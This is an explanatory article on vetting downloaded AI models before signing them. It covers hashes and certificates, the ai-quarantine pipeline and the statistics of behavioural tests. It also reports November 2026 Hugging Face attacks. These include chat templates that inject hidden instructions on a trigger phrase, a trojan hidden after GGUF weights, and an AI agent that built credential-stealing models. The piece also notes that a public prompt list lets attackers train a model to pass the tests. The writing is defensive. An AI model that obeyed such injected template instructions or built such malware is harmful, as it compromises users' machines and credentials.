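# Vetting AI models in a behavioural sandbox before signing them with an organisation's keys

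## What it means to vet a model and to sign it

Vetting an AI model means checking a model from outside an organisation before anyone inside relies on it. Signing a model means attaching cryptographic data to its files so that a computer can later check who approved them and whether anyone has changed them since. Both practices matter because most organisations download large models trained by others and run them on their own machines, next to their own data. The models often come from Hugging Face, a company whose website lets anyone publish and download them.

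An organisation can combine vetting and signing in an automated sequence of checks called a vetting pipeline. The pipeline takes a candidate model, which the organisation has received but not yet approved, and inspects its files, runs it in isolation, records what it does and decides whether it passes. The pipeline uses the organisation's own key to sign the models that pass, and production systems load only models with that signature.

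### What arrives in a download

A downloaded model is a folder of files. By far the largest files hold the weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. In one example in Hugging Face's documentation, the weights take up about 16 gigabytes across four files, or roughly eight billion numbers at the common precision of two bytes each. A small configuration file describes the model's architecture, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. The tokenizer files specify how to split text into tokens, the numbered pieces on which the model operates. Another file may set how the model picks its next token, including the "temperature", which controls how random the choice is.

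A chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, and the chat template turns a conversation into that sequence and marks who is speaking. The template is easy to overlook because it often sits in the tokenizer's configuration file and looks like formatting, but it is a small program. According to Hugging Face's *Template writing*, its language permits "Python-like code", and a template can run past a hundred lines and read the user's messages, the list of tools available to the model and the current date. Someone who alters the template can therefore change how a model behaves without changing its weights, as *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) demonstrated.

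Some models also come with their own Python code, usually because standard software does not support their design. Loading such a model can mean running the publisher's code on the user's computer. Hugging Face advises users to allow this only for publishers they trust and only after reading the code. vLLM's documentation page *Integration with Hugging Face* describes how the program, which serves models to users, starts up. vLLM reads the configuration first and imports code from the model's folder only if the operator has switched that option on. It looks for weights in safetensors, a file format that holds numbers and no instructions. If it finds none, it falls back by default to an older format that can also carry instructions.

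All these files together make up the artifact, and a pipeline that checks only the weights has left much of it unexamined.

### Why nobody can read the weights for intent

An auditor who suspects sabotage in ordinary software can read its source code, where a line that deletes files after a certain date is visible even if its author tried to disguise it. A model's weights contain no such line. The blogger jifengwu2k (2026) notes in *Hugging Face Model Repositories* that a weight file holds named arrays of numbers, and that even the names are only conventions until code interprets them. One array might be a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 decimals, and nothing in it marks a number as helping to answer tax questions or to carry out a hidden rule to leak passwords. A learned behaviour usually depends on many weights, each of which contributes to many behaviours.

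Researchers can trace some behaviours to parts of a network, but no existing method lets an auditor inspect eight billion weights and certify that they contain no hidden rule of this kind. The practical alternative is to run the model and watch what it does. This gives evidence about its behaviour on the inputs the tester tried, and weaker evidence about its behaviour on other inputs.

### Hostile files, tampering and backdoors

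A model file can contain code that attacks the computer that loads it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries call one form of this a serialisation attack. An attacker inserts malicious code when the model is serialised, or packed into a file for storage or sharing, and the code runs when a user opens the file, before the model produces any output. The main defence is a static scan, which checks the files for known malware, or for instructions where only numbers belong, without running the model. Refusing file formats that can carry instructions removes much of the problem. A sandbox also helps, because code that the scan missed runs in isolation, where it can do less damage and leaves a record. Malware is harder for scanners to detect when its author has hidden pieces of it in the weights or the metadata, which the agencies note antivirus software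 may not check.

Someone can also tamper with a model by editing or swapping its files in transit from the publisher or, later, between the organisation's test bench and its production servers. The altered model may still load and run normally, and a scanner may find nothing wrong, because slightly different weights are not malware. Running the model in a sandbox gives evidence only about the copy in the sandbox. Signatures exist to detect such changes. As HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security tools, explains, a scan shows what a model contained when it was scanned, and a signature shows that the model now going into service is the same one.

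Someone may also have trained a model to misbehave. A backdoor is behaviour deliberately built into a model that appears only under a chosen condition, its trigger, such as a phrase, a date or the presence of a particular tool. When the backdoor sits in the weights, an ordinary file scan finds nothing because the files are well formed and contain no malicious code. The publisher's signature is also valid because the files haven't changed since release. Of the three defences, only the behavioural sandbox, where the pipeline runs the model and records its outputs and actions, can produce evidence of the backdoor, and it will miss the backdoor if the test never sets off the trigger.

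### Hashes, keys and certificates

Suppose a pipeline has approved a model whose settings file gives a temperature of 0.7. The pipeline computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, for this file and every other file in the artifact. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US standards institute NIST, specifies SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit hash whatever the file's size. Any change to a file will almost certainly change its hash, and no one can feasibly construct two different files with the same hash. The second property matters here because the supplier of a candidate model may be the attacker. If they could prepare a harmless and a harmful version with the same hash, they could submit the harmless one for testing and switch them afterwards.

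The pipeline lists the files and their hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, which requires a pair of keys. In NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer produces the signature with a private key, which must stay secret. Anyone who holds the matching public key can verify the signature but cannot use that key to sign.

Now somebody changes one byte in the settings file, turning the 7 into a 9. When the production server recomputes the hash, the result does not match the manifest, so verification fails and the server refuses to load the model. Updating the manifest to match would not help an attacker, because the signature belongs to the old manifest and signing the new one requires the private key. Verification would also fail if the edit were an improvement.

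A public key is only a number and does not show who owns it. In NIST's example, anyone with a working key pair could sign a message and pass it off as the US President's. To show ownership, a trusted party called a certificate authority signs a certificate, which is a record that ties a public key to its owner. The authorities, certificates and keys together form a public-key infrastructure (PKI), which an organisation can run for itself. *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI)* (2025), a short guide from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, recommends a root authority with intermediate authorities beneath it, each of which issues certificates for particular uses, such as signing code. Software that verifies a signature follows the chain of certificates and checks that each one is authentic, in date and not revoked. All of this depends on how well the organisation guards its private keys.

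### From arrival to production

The pipeline usually starts by downloading a fixed version of the model, because the files behind a model's name can change. It hashes every file immediately. If the publisher signed the model, the pipeline verifies that signature, which rules out tampering after the publisher signed it. The pipeline puts the files in quarantine, where no production system can read them.

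The static scan comes next, before anything loads the model, because a hostile file can run malicious code when it is loaded. If the scan finds nothing, the pipeline starts the model in the behavioural sandbox with the template and settings that production will use. The pipeline then sends prompts, offers the model imitation tools, and records its answers and any attempt to open files or reach the network.

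A rule then turns these records into a decision. A strict rule has a high false positive rate, which is the share of harmless models it flags. Staff who see many false alarms learn to approve models without checking them carefully. A lax rule approves more harmful models.

Before signing, the pipeline should hash the files again and check that the hashes match those taken when the files arrived. Otherwise, it could sign an untested file that someone swapped in during the test. The pipeline can also sign an attestation, a statement by a named party that something is true of the artifact, such as that it passed a given version of the tests on a given day.

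The last step happens in production, every time a model loads. The server, or an admission control system that decides which workloads may start, verifies the signature and the hashes. This check has to cover every file the server reads. vLLM, for example, lets an operator pair a model with another model's tokenizer. It also downloads files from Hugging Face if the operator gives it a public model name and it has no local copy. Either feature can bring in unsigned files even when the model's signature is valid. Engineers also often quantise a model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. This produces new files that the old signature does not cover, and it sometimes changes the model's behaviour in ways the earlier test did not measure.

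### What a signature is evidence of

A signature shows who approved which bytes, but only the test can provide evidence of how the model behaves. Industry accounts of signing are fairly careful about this distinction. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), presents signing as a way to verify where a model came from and whether it is genuine. CoSAI's *Building Trust in AI Supply Chains* describes a signature as protecting a claim made by the model's producer. Google (2023), while promoting signatures for models, granted that signing "cannot answer every question" about a model.

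In a vetting pipeline, the organisation itself makes the claim, which amounts to "this artifact passed our checks". If the checks missed a backdoor, the signature remains valid, and every production server will load only the backdoored model. HiddenLayer cites a case from conventional software in which malware was trusted because it was signed, although nobody had verified that its content was safe.

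The signature is still useful because it lets an organisation check that the copy in service is the one it tested. If the organisation later learns of a backdoor, it can identify the affected files by their hashes, find the servers that run them and withdraw its approval.

### What eight countries' agencies ask for

The Australian Cyber Security Centre published its supply-chain guidance in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026. Its partners are agencies of Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations*). The guidance is advice, and each organisation decides which measures to put first. Among other additions, the March revision has new sections on quarantining and testing data and on testing model performance (Australian Cyber Security Centre, *Artificial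 intelligence and machine learning*, 2026).

For models, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners ask organisations to "validate them at the point of retrieval" and to keep monitoring them afterwards. Their guidance says organisations should prefer file formats that cannot execute code, treat everything from the web as untrusted, and check a model's integrity with checksums, hashes and digital signatures. It also says they should keep a registry of model versions that have been "verified, tested, and approved for use", and verify and test each new version before approving it. The guidance thus treats verifying and testing as separate duties. Its passage on data, to which the advice on models refers back, notes that an integrity check "only verifies integrity against the source" and does not cover anything done before publication. A model would therefore pass the check even if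 its publisher had trained a backdoor into it.

The guidance gives less detailed advice on testing. It recommends that organisations test a model at the start and periodically, to confirm that its behaviour is "as expected and consistent", and that they protect their reference data, because a poisoned reference makes the comparison useless. Deviations may indicate poisoning, and these tests should catch a model that has become generally worse or more biased. But the guidance defines a backdoored model as one that performs normally until something activates it, so such a model would show no deviation in a test that lacked the trigger. The guidance describes no method of searching for triggers. It does recommend monitoring inputs and outputs in production, where outliers could indicate a backdoor, but by then the model is already in use.

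The full pipeline also goes beyond the guidance in two respects. The agencies tell organisations to quarantine outside data on isolated systems, but give no equivalent instruction for models. They also do not ask an organisation to sign what it has approved with its own keys; a plain list of approved versions would satisfy the wording about a registry. The agencies warn that the effectiveness of the scanners and other tools a pipeline would depend on "can be hard to verify", and they leave users to assess each tool before relying on it.

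## An open-source pipeline from download to signed verdict: ai-quarantine

SecAI-Hub's *ai-quarantine* is an open-source vetting pipeline. It runs a downloaded model through up to seven stages of checks, moves it into a registry of approved models if it passes, and writes a verdict file that it can sign. It is part of SecAI-Hub's *SecAI OS*, an operating system for running AI models on a machine that blocks outgoing network traffic by default.

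ai-quarantine is a small project. SecAI-Hub has issued no numbered release of it, and the SecAI OS repository showed no forks, which are copies other developers make to work on a program. SecAI-Hub has also published no detection rates, so outsiders can't tell what share of bad models the pipeline catches. But the documentation gives the settings of most stages, and a reader can work out from them what a pass means.

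Suppose an engineer wants to use a chat model that comes as a GGUF file. GGUF is the format of llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running models on ordinary computers, and it packs the weights, tokenizer, settings and chat template into a single file. The engineer puts the file in a quarantine folder that ai-quarantine watches, and the checks start automatically.

### From web address to static scan

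The first stage checks the file's web address against an allowlist of address prefixes written by the operator. A prefix that covers all of Hugging Face admits anything uploaded there, while one for a single publisher's account admits only files from that account. Someone who takes over the account could still get files past this check.

The second stage is a format gate. It accepts GGUF, safetensors and the folders that image models come in, and it rejects pickle files along with the .pt and .bin files that often contain pickle. Pickle is Python's format for storing objects, and a pickle file can hold instructions that Python carries out while loading it. The gate also validates the file's header, so a pickle file renamed to end in .gguf should not pass.

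An organisation that uses this gate has to do without pickle-based models unless the publisher also offers them in a safer format. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%), including repositories of NVIDIA, IBM and OpenAI.

The third stage checks the file's SHA-256 hash. For a model from the internet, the hash must match one that the operator has already recorded in a lock file. For a local file, the pipeline uses a looser rule called trust on first use. It records the hash the first time it checks the file and rejects the file if the hash later changes, so it cannot detect alterations made before the file arrived.

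The fourth stage uses Cosign, a signing tool from the open-source Sigstore project, to verify the publisher's signature "where available". A failed verification is grounds for rejection, but a model with no signature can apparently go on to the next stage.

The fifth stage is the static scan. ModelScan and Fickling look for dangerous code in stored models, and ModelAudit can double-check their results. An entropy check measures how random the bytes look, which can reveal encrypted or compressed data where it doesn't belong. Another check looks for oddities in the statistical distribution of the weights, and gguf-guard, a separate scanner, looks for oddities in the weights of GGUF files.

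Published tests of some of these tools show high error rates. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) tested them on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models that other researchers had collected to study pickle attacks. ModelScan missed 9 of the malicious models and wrongly flagged 16 harmless ones. ModelAudit missed only 2 but wrongly flagged 91. Fickling could not read PyTorch's archive formats, caught 2 of the malicious models and flagged every harmless one. Qin and colleagues likewise found that Fickling flagged more than 99% of the harmless models it could scan.

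Those rates are of little use for judging the engineer's file, however, because ai-quarantine would have rejected almost all of the models in these tests at the format gate. That gate probably gives more protection against hostile code than the scanners that run after it, and it doesn't need to recognise any particular attack. Fickling analyses pickle, so it has little to examine in a GGUF file.

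ModelAudit has more to check in GGUF files. According to Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners*, it checks that the file's header and arrays are well formed, searches the metadata for suspicious content, and looks for sizes that would exhaust the computer's memory. It also inspects chat templates for code that could escape the template language and run on the machine, which a known flaw in one Python package for llama.cpp allowed. A backdoored template can work without such code, using the template language as intended to add an instruction whenever a certain phrase comes up. None of the template checks that Promptfoo lists targets this.

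ModelAudit's own test for backdoors in the weights won't help the engineer either. It looks for neurons whose weights lie far from the rest of their layer, by default three standard deviations or more. Promptfoo switches this test off by default for large language models, whose weights naturally vary a lot, and does not list GGUF among the formats the test covers. That leaves gguf-guard and the pipeline's own check of the weights, and SecAI-Hub gives no figures for how often either finds a backdoor.

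### The behavioural sandbox

The sixth stage is the first to run the model. The pipeline loads it into llama-server, llama.cpp's server program, sends it 41 adversarial prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, and checks the answers against more than 50 danger patterns. SecAI-Hub lists only 22 prompts, in ten categories of attack, for the same stage in SecAI OS. The two lists may come from different versions, so an operator would want to know which one is installed. The operator can also add garak, an open-source program that probes language models for weaknesses.

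Pattern matching is fast and always gives the same result for the same answer, but it can only detect wording that someone anticipated when writing the patterns. It can miss a harmful answer phrased in an unexpected way, and it can wrongly flag a refusal that repeats part of the request.

SecAI-Hub doesn't specify how many times the pipeline asks each prompt, or at what temperature. Both matter, because a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on each prompt under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. Judging a single answer gave a different result from the majority of the 20 for about 7.5% of prompts. At that rate, a pipeline that asked 41 prompts once each would misjudge about three of them. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that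 failures still occurred about 5.5% of the time at temperature zero, and became more frequent as the temperature rose.

The sandbox runs the model only on the CPU, which keeps it away from the graphics driver, large and complicated software that an attacker might exploit. llama-server accepts connections only at 127.0.0.1, the computer's address for itself, so no other machine can reach it. The pipeline gives the server up to 120 seconds to start, runs the prompts, then immediately shuts it down and keeps nothing from the session.

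Further limits apply when the operator installs ai-quarantine as a service under systemd, which manages services on most Linux machines. The service can use at most 4 gigabytes of memory and run at most 128 tasks at once. A filter allows only certain system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. The file system is read-only for the service, and users' home folders are inaccessible to it.

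Even at half a byte per weight, a model with eight billion weights takes up about four gigabytes, which leaves almost no room under the four-gigabyte limit for the program's own memory. llama-server can leave part of a file on disk and read it as needed, but that would be slow, so an operator who wants to test larger models will probably have to raise the limit. A safetensors model would need converting before this test because llama-server reads GGUF, and the test would then be run on a different file from the one that goes into service.

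The protection against outgoing connections is weaker than SecAI-Hub claims. Its documentation says llama-server has "no outbound networking capability", but Debian's manual page for the program lists options for downloading a model from a web address or from Docker Hub. Keeping the server off the internet therefore depends on how the pipeline starts it and on any firewall around it. SecAI OS provides a firewall that blocks outgoing traffic by default, but the container command in SecAI-Hub's instructions gives ai-quarantine the host machine's full network. An operator who copies that command needs to add restrictions separately.

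This outer isolation matters because the file under test might attack llama-server itself. llama.cpp's *SECURITY.md* calls it "crucial" to run models in an isolated environment, and Cyera's *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* reports ten flaws in llama.cpp, five still unpatched on 1 June 2026. SecAI-Hub's *Security Policy* treats such flaws as the responsibility of llama.cpp's developers, so the operator has to track them and install the fixes.

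The evidence from this stage consists of the model's answers. A filter blocks forbidden system calls, but SecAI-Hub doesn't describe using the calls as evidence about the model. Ali and Case built a sandbox, ModelShield, that does use them. It feeds the model made-up inputs, records the system calls that follow, and works out which of them the model caused. On the 336 models described above, it raised no false alarms and caught 47 of the 84 malicious ones. Most of the malicious models it missed either failed to run properly or did something harmless, such as printing a message. ModelShield would catch a model file that opens a connection to an attacker, which a list of danger patterns might miss, but it would not detect dangerous advice in a model's answers.

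Neither method tests an agent. In ai-quarantine's sandbox, the model receives a prompt and returns text, and it has no email account, shell or database to misuse. In *Testing infrastructure red teaming with abliterated models*, Belio (2026) reports testing an agent built with OpenClaw. The test used 15 custom garak probes in six categories of attack, and Belio sent the agent 91 adversarial prompts at each of three levels of protection. A tester can check what such an agent does with its tools as well as what it writes. If the engineer's company later connects its approved chat model to customer records and lets it send messages, the company can infer very little from ai-quarantine's pass about how the model will use that access.

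The seventh stage applies only to diffusion models, which generate images. Such a model usually arrives as a folder with several components, and the pipeline checks that the configuration is intact and the components are valid. It also checks for symbolic links, which are entries that point to files elsewhere, because a link could make the production server load an unscanned file from outside the folder. SecAI-Hub runs the behavioural test only on language models, so the pipeline can approve an image model without testing any of the images it generates.

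### One failed stage is enough

The pipeline rejects a model if any stage fails. A bad model therefore has to get past every stage, but each stage can also wrongly reject a harmless model, so false alarms add up. If six stages each wrongly rejected 2% of harmless models, independently of one another, the pipeline would reject 1 − 0.98^6 of them, or about 11%. The rule for failing an individual stage is less clear. The operator's policy file contains thresholds, so a model may be able to pass the behavioural test with a few flagged answers.

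SecAI-Hub supplies two ready-made policies: the appliance profile, which it recommends for production, and the standalone profile, which is for developers' own machines and automated build systems. Both enable all seven stages but differ in what happens when a stage can't do its work.

| Setting | Production profile | Developer profile |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | Required | Not required |
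| gguf-guard scan | Required | Not required |
| Missing scanner | Model rejected | Warning; optional scanners skipped |

The developer profile makes sense on a laptop without llama-server, where the alternative would be to reject every model. But it lets a model pass without ever having run, so anyone who sees a "passed" verdict needs to know which profile produced it.

A gap of this kind can mislead users. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face labelled two malicious test files "Safe" because none of the site's scanners supported their format, Skops. ai-quarantine's production profile prevents one version of this mistake by treating an absent scanner as a failure, but it doesn't help when an installed scanner can't interpret the file and reports no problem.

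Instead of relying on a purely automatic rule, people can review the results. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) proposes this for software modules, the reusable components from which programmers and AI systems assemble programs. After automated checks, human auditors read the scan reports, inspect sensitive parts of the code and consider how someone might abuse the module. The module then runs in a sandbox, and modules that pass receive a graded level of assurance.

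The human step suits source code better than it suits models, because no auditor can read a model's weights. But a person could read a hundred-line chat template, which ai-quarantine's scanners check only for certain kinds of attack, and could decide whether a flagged answer was really harmful. SecAI-Hub advertises the lack of a human step as a convenience, since users never have to operate the security tools themselves. Its pipeline also deletes a rejected model immediately, so anyone who suspects a false alarm has to download the file again.

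### What 41 clean answers establish

Suppose the engineer's model gives no bad answer to any of the 41 prompts. How often might it still give one?

If a model fails on a fraction p of some kind of prompt, the chance that it gets through n independently chosen prompts of that kind without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

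p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The bound is 7.0% for 41 prompts, or about one answer in 14, and 0.3% for 1,000 prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, links this calculation to the "rule of three" from medical statistics, which puts the bound at roughly 3 divided by n after n trials without an event.

The 95% confidence level describes the method. If the true failure rate were above 7%, a run of 41 prompts would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the engineer's model fails less than 7% of the time, because that chance also depends on how common bad models are among those that arrive.

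The table shows how the bound falls as the number of prompts grows, and how easily a model with a low failure rate passes a short test.

| Prompts, all with clean answers | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a clean run if the model fails 1 time in 100 | Chance of a clean run if it fails 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 12.7% | 80% | 98% |
| 41 | 7.0% | 66% | 96% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5% | 74% |
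| 1,000 | 0.3% | under 0.01% | 37% |

A model that misbehaves once in every hundred answers would thus pass the 41-prompt test about two times in three. If a thousand employees each asked it ten such questions a day, it would misbehave about a hundred times daily.

Even the 7% bound depends on conditions that ai-quarantine may not meet. The formula assumes that no answer was flagged. If the operator's threshold lets a model pass with one flagged answer in 41, the bound for that model rises to about 11%. The bound also covers only answers that match a danger pattern, so it doesn't limit how common other harmful answers are.

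The prompts also have to be independent. Test writers often produce several prompts from one template, and a model that resists one of them will probably resist the others. Kaur corrects for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how closely results within a family agree, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 41 prompts came in families of four with ρ at 0.5, they would count as only about 16 independent prompts, and the bound would be nearer 17%. Kaur regards using this reduced number as an approximation, but related prompts certainly weaken the evidence.

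A more basic difficulty is that the calculation treats the 41 prompts as a random sample from a larger population of similar prompts, when they are a fixed list. The list is also public, since the project is open source, so someone who wants to get a harmful model past the pipeline can train it to answer all the prompts well. An organisation could make this harder by writing its own prompts, keeping them secret and drawing a fresh selection for each model.

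Running more prompts doesn't help with a kind of input that the test never draws. Suppose a model leaks confidential text whenever a particular twelve-character string appears in the prompt, and behaves perfectly otherwise. A million clean answers to ordinary adversarial prompts would lower the upper bound on the failure rate for such prompts to 0.0003%, but the test would still allow any failure rate from 0 to 100% on prompts with the string. Kaur makes the general point that a clean test puts no limit on harm in use without some assumption that links the test prompts to the inputs a model will meet.

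Real prompts differ from test prompts. Kaur used two measures of text similarity to compare two widely used sets of adversarial prompts with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chatbots. On both measures, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Because the comparison covers ordinary use, it doesn't establish how closely the test prompts resemble what real attackers write.

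The missing detection rates matter for the same reason. The strength of a pass as evidence depends on how often both good and bad models pass. Suppose the test rejected 90% of bad models and 10% of good ones. A good model would then be nine times as likely to pass as a bad one, and a pass would be useful evidence. If the test still rejected 90% of bad models but also rejected 85% of good ones, a good model would be only one and a half times as likely to pass. A backdoored model whose trigger is not among the prompts, and which otherwise behaves like a harmless model, is just as likely to pass as the harmless one, so a pass provides no evidence either way about the backdoor.

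Kaur recommends measuring how often a test catches bad models by running it on reference models known to have the harmful capability. SecAI-Hub could do this with models that its developers had deliberately spoiled. How often a test rejects acceptable models is harder to estimate, and Kaur asks testers to state that rate or at least put a limit on it. SecAI-Hub lists 1,583 automated tests for SecAI OS as a whole, but these check that the software works as its developers intended and don't measure either rate.

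### The verdict file and the key that signs it

When the engineer's model passes, ai-quarantine writes a verdict file and stores it next to the model. The file contains the model's hash and size, the address and revision it came from, and the time and machine of the approval. It also lists the scanner versions, a hash of the policy file in force, and a pass or fail for each stage. A reader who knows the production policy's hash can use the policy hash in the file to tell a production verdict from one issued under the developer profile.

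If a signing key is available, the pipeline uses Cosign to sign the verdict file. The verdict takes the place of a manifest, so a server has to check the model's hash as well as the signature. For a GGUF model, that hash also covers the chat template. A safetensors model usually keeps its template in a separate file, and the verdict format holds only one artifact hash, so the operator has to cover the accompanying files another way.

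Production software gets the model from a companion program, SecAI-Hub's *ai-model-registry*. The registry gives out a model's location only while the model's status is "trusted". It verifies the hash before granting that status, and an administrator can later revoke it. Changing a model's status requires a secret token, but the registry lets anyone with the token promote a newly arrived model that no scanner has checked. Someone who steals the token can therefore skip all the tests, so it needs as much protection as the signing key.

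ai-quarantine also records every decision in a log, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes the tenth entry from "failed" to "passed", its hash no longer matches the one stored in the eleventh, and a program that checks the chain will find the break. This protects against a careless edit more than against a determined intruder. Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can change the tenth entry and then recompute all the later hashes, since doing so requires no secret. They can also delete the most recent entries without breaking the chain. To detect either change, the organisation has to copy the latest hash regularly to a place the intruder can't reach.

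Neither the log nor the verdict file includes the model's answers to the 41 prompts. If somebody discovers a backdoor a year later, investigators can see that the model passed the behavioural stage. But unless the operator saved the detailed results separately, they can't read its answers and would have to run the test again.

The pipeline signs verdicts with a plain key pair and keeps the private key in a file on its machine. The public key has no certificate, so it has no expiry date and no authority can revoke it. Each server that checks verdicts must get the public key from a trusted source. If a thief copies the private key, the organisation must replace the public key on every server and decide which old verdicts it still trusts. The machine is also a risky place for a key because it runs untrusted models. SecAI OS can keep keys in a hardware chip, which makes them harder to copy, although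 an intruder who controls the machine may still be able to use them.

An organisation can instead move the signing to a separate service on another machine and give that service a certificate from the organisation's certificate authority. The pipeline would send its verdict to the service. Before signing, the service would check that the request came from the pipeline, that the policy hash belonged to the production profile and that every required stage had passed. Servers that already trust the organisation's root certificate could verify the signature without receiving a new key, and the certificate would show which service had signed. If something went wrong, the authority could revoke the certificate.

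An intruder on the pipeline's machine would then have no key to steal, but could still send the service false verdicts. The service would sign them, because it can't distinguish a false "passed" from a true one without repeating the test. But the service could compute each model's hash itself and keep its own list of everything it had signed. When the organisation discovered the intrusion, it could use that list to find and withdraw every model approved since the intruder arrived.

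## Malicious model files on Hugging Face in November 2026

In the last week of November 2026, security researchers reported two attacks on people who download models from Hugging Face. In one, an attacker attached a Windows trojan to models in the GGUF format and, a few days later, changed their chat templates to get the trojan running. In the other, an AI agent published fake models that steal passwords and keys from machines that load them.

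### A trojan switched on later

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November for the security project Malspark. The scan found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total, all still online the next day. Their publishers offered them as "uncensored" models, meaning models altered so that they no longer refuse requests.

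Two of the five, with 1,946 downloads, came from an account called Mir2k. The account was new and created 14 repositories on 22 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), a summary of Düzgün's findings. Twelve were empty and were named after models that people expected to come out soon. Mir2k uploaded working models to the other two, with a trojan called ollie inside the file. Ollie gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer and can record keystrokes, take webcam pictures and steal passwords saved in the browser.

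A table near the start of a GGUF file lists where each array of weights begins and how long it is, and programs such as llama.cpp read only those stretches. Mir2k put the trojan after the last array, so it could go unnoticed while the models loaded and answered as they would have without it.

For the first few days, nothing in the models would start the trojan. On 26 November, Mir2k twice replaced the chat templates of both models. The new templates added a hidden system message instructing the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, a command-line tool in Windows. A user who copied and ran the command would extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

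The figure of "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title is therefore too high. Düzgün acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before the 26th got the trojan without the command, and later users were infected only if they ran the command.

The other three models came from an account called timdedid and were identical copies of one small model. When a user's message contained the words "What is", their template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. This attack works without any human mistake, but only if the model is part of an agent with permission to run commands.

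Researchers had warned about both kinds of template. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described poisoned GGUF templates in July 2025. For *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, researchers uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face as a test, and the site's scanners did not flag them. The researchers told Hugging Face and the makers of LM Studio, a popular program for running models at home, before publishing, but neither had committed to a fix by the time the paper came out. Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attacker who planted a program after the weights in a model file and switched on the template days later.

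### Fake models built by an AI agent

JFrog, a software security company, reported the other attack on 24 November in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the report in detail. JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent designed to attack computer systems, had built, uploaded and tested the models. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

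The agent first published a fake version of a small Llama model. The files contained a program that collects passwords and access keys from the machine it runs on and sends them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine, apparently as a test. It published the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list, and JFrog could tell from these that an agent had made the program.

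The account then uploaded nine malformed repositories to probe how software loads tokenizers. Five hours after the first model, it published another that contained code and configuration but no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had reached a real victim.

### Why loading a model can run code

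The fake Llama model had three ways of running its code, and each works on different software.

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes pickle as the default format for PyTorch weights. An instruction in a pickle file can call a function that runs a system command. Python carries out the instructions in order, so a malicious one near the beginning runs even if the file is broken further on. ReversingLabs, a security company, found malicious models on Hugging Face with broken pickle files that the site's scanner, Picklescan, could not scan properly. Picklescan also relies on a list of dangerous functions, and researchers at Checkmarx found functions missing from the list that could run code. JFrog's *Unveiling 3 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in PickleScan* described three more ways to get past the scanner.

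A safer default in the loading software protects users better than a longer list. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default accepted only what it needs to rebuild weights. ThreatRoundup notes that this setting blocks the pickle files in the fake Llama model.

The agent's models also contained custom Python code. A line in the configuration file names the Python files that define the model. If the user has turned on the `trust_remote_code` option, the loading software imports those files before it reads any weights. The code can therefore attack the computer even if the model has no weights, and a scanner that looks only for bad pickle files will not detect it. Mascellino (2026) reported in July, in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, that flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library, had let repositories run code even with the option off until version 0.38.0 fixed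 them in May.

The last way was a chat template written to break out of the template language and run Python on the host. JFrog knows of only one public case in which this works for GGUF files, a llama-cpp-python flaw fixed in version 0.2.72. Hugging Face's Transformers library also renders templates in a restricted environment that blocks the attempt, but ThreatRoundup warns that some servers do not. The Mir2k and timdedid templates only added text for the model to read, so even an up-to-date template engine renders them normally.

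ai-quarantine would probably have stopped the agent's models early. Its format gate rejects pickle files, the weightless model gives it no model file to accept, and llama-server does not import a repository's Python code. A pipeline that tests models with Transformers and allows custom code would have run the stealer inside its sandbox. How much that cost would depend on what the sandbox contained. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* advises running the first test with no access to credentials, production systems or sensitive data, which would have left the stealer little to take.

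The sandbox's network rules also matter, because the stealer sent the stolen data to Hugging Face, a site that many companies allow so they can download models. ThreatRoundup recommends letting model servers download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads to it. Two weeks earlier, *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that criminals were using ARTEX agents to steal signing certificates, which is another reason to keep the signing key on another machine.

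### What safetensors fixes

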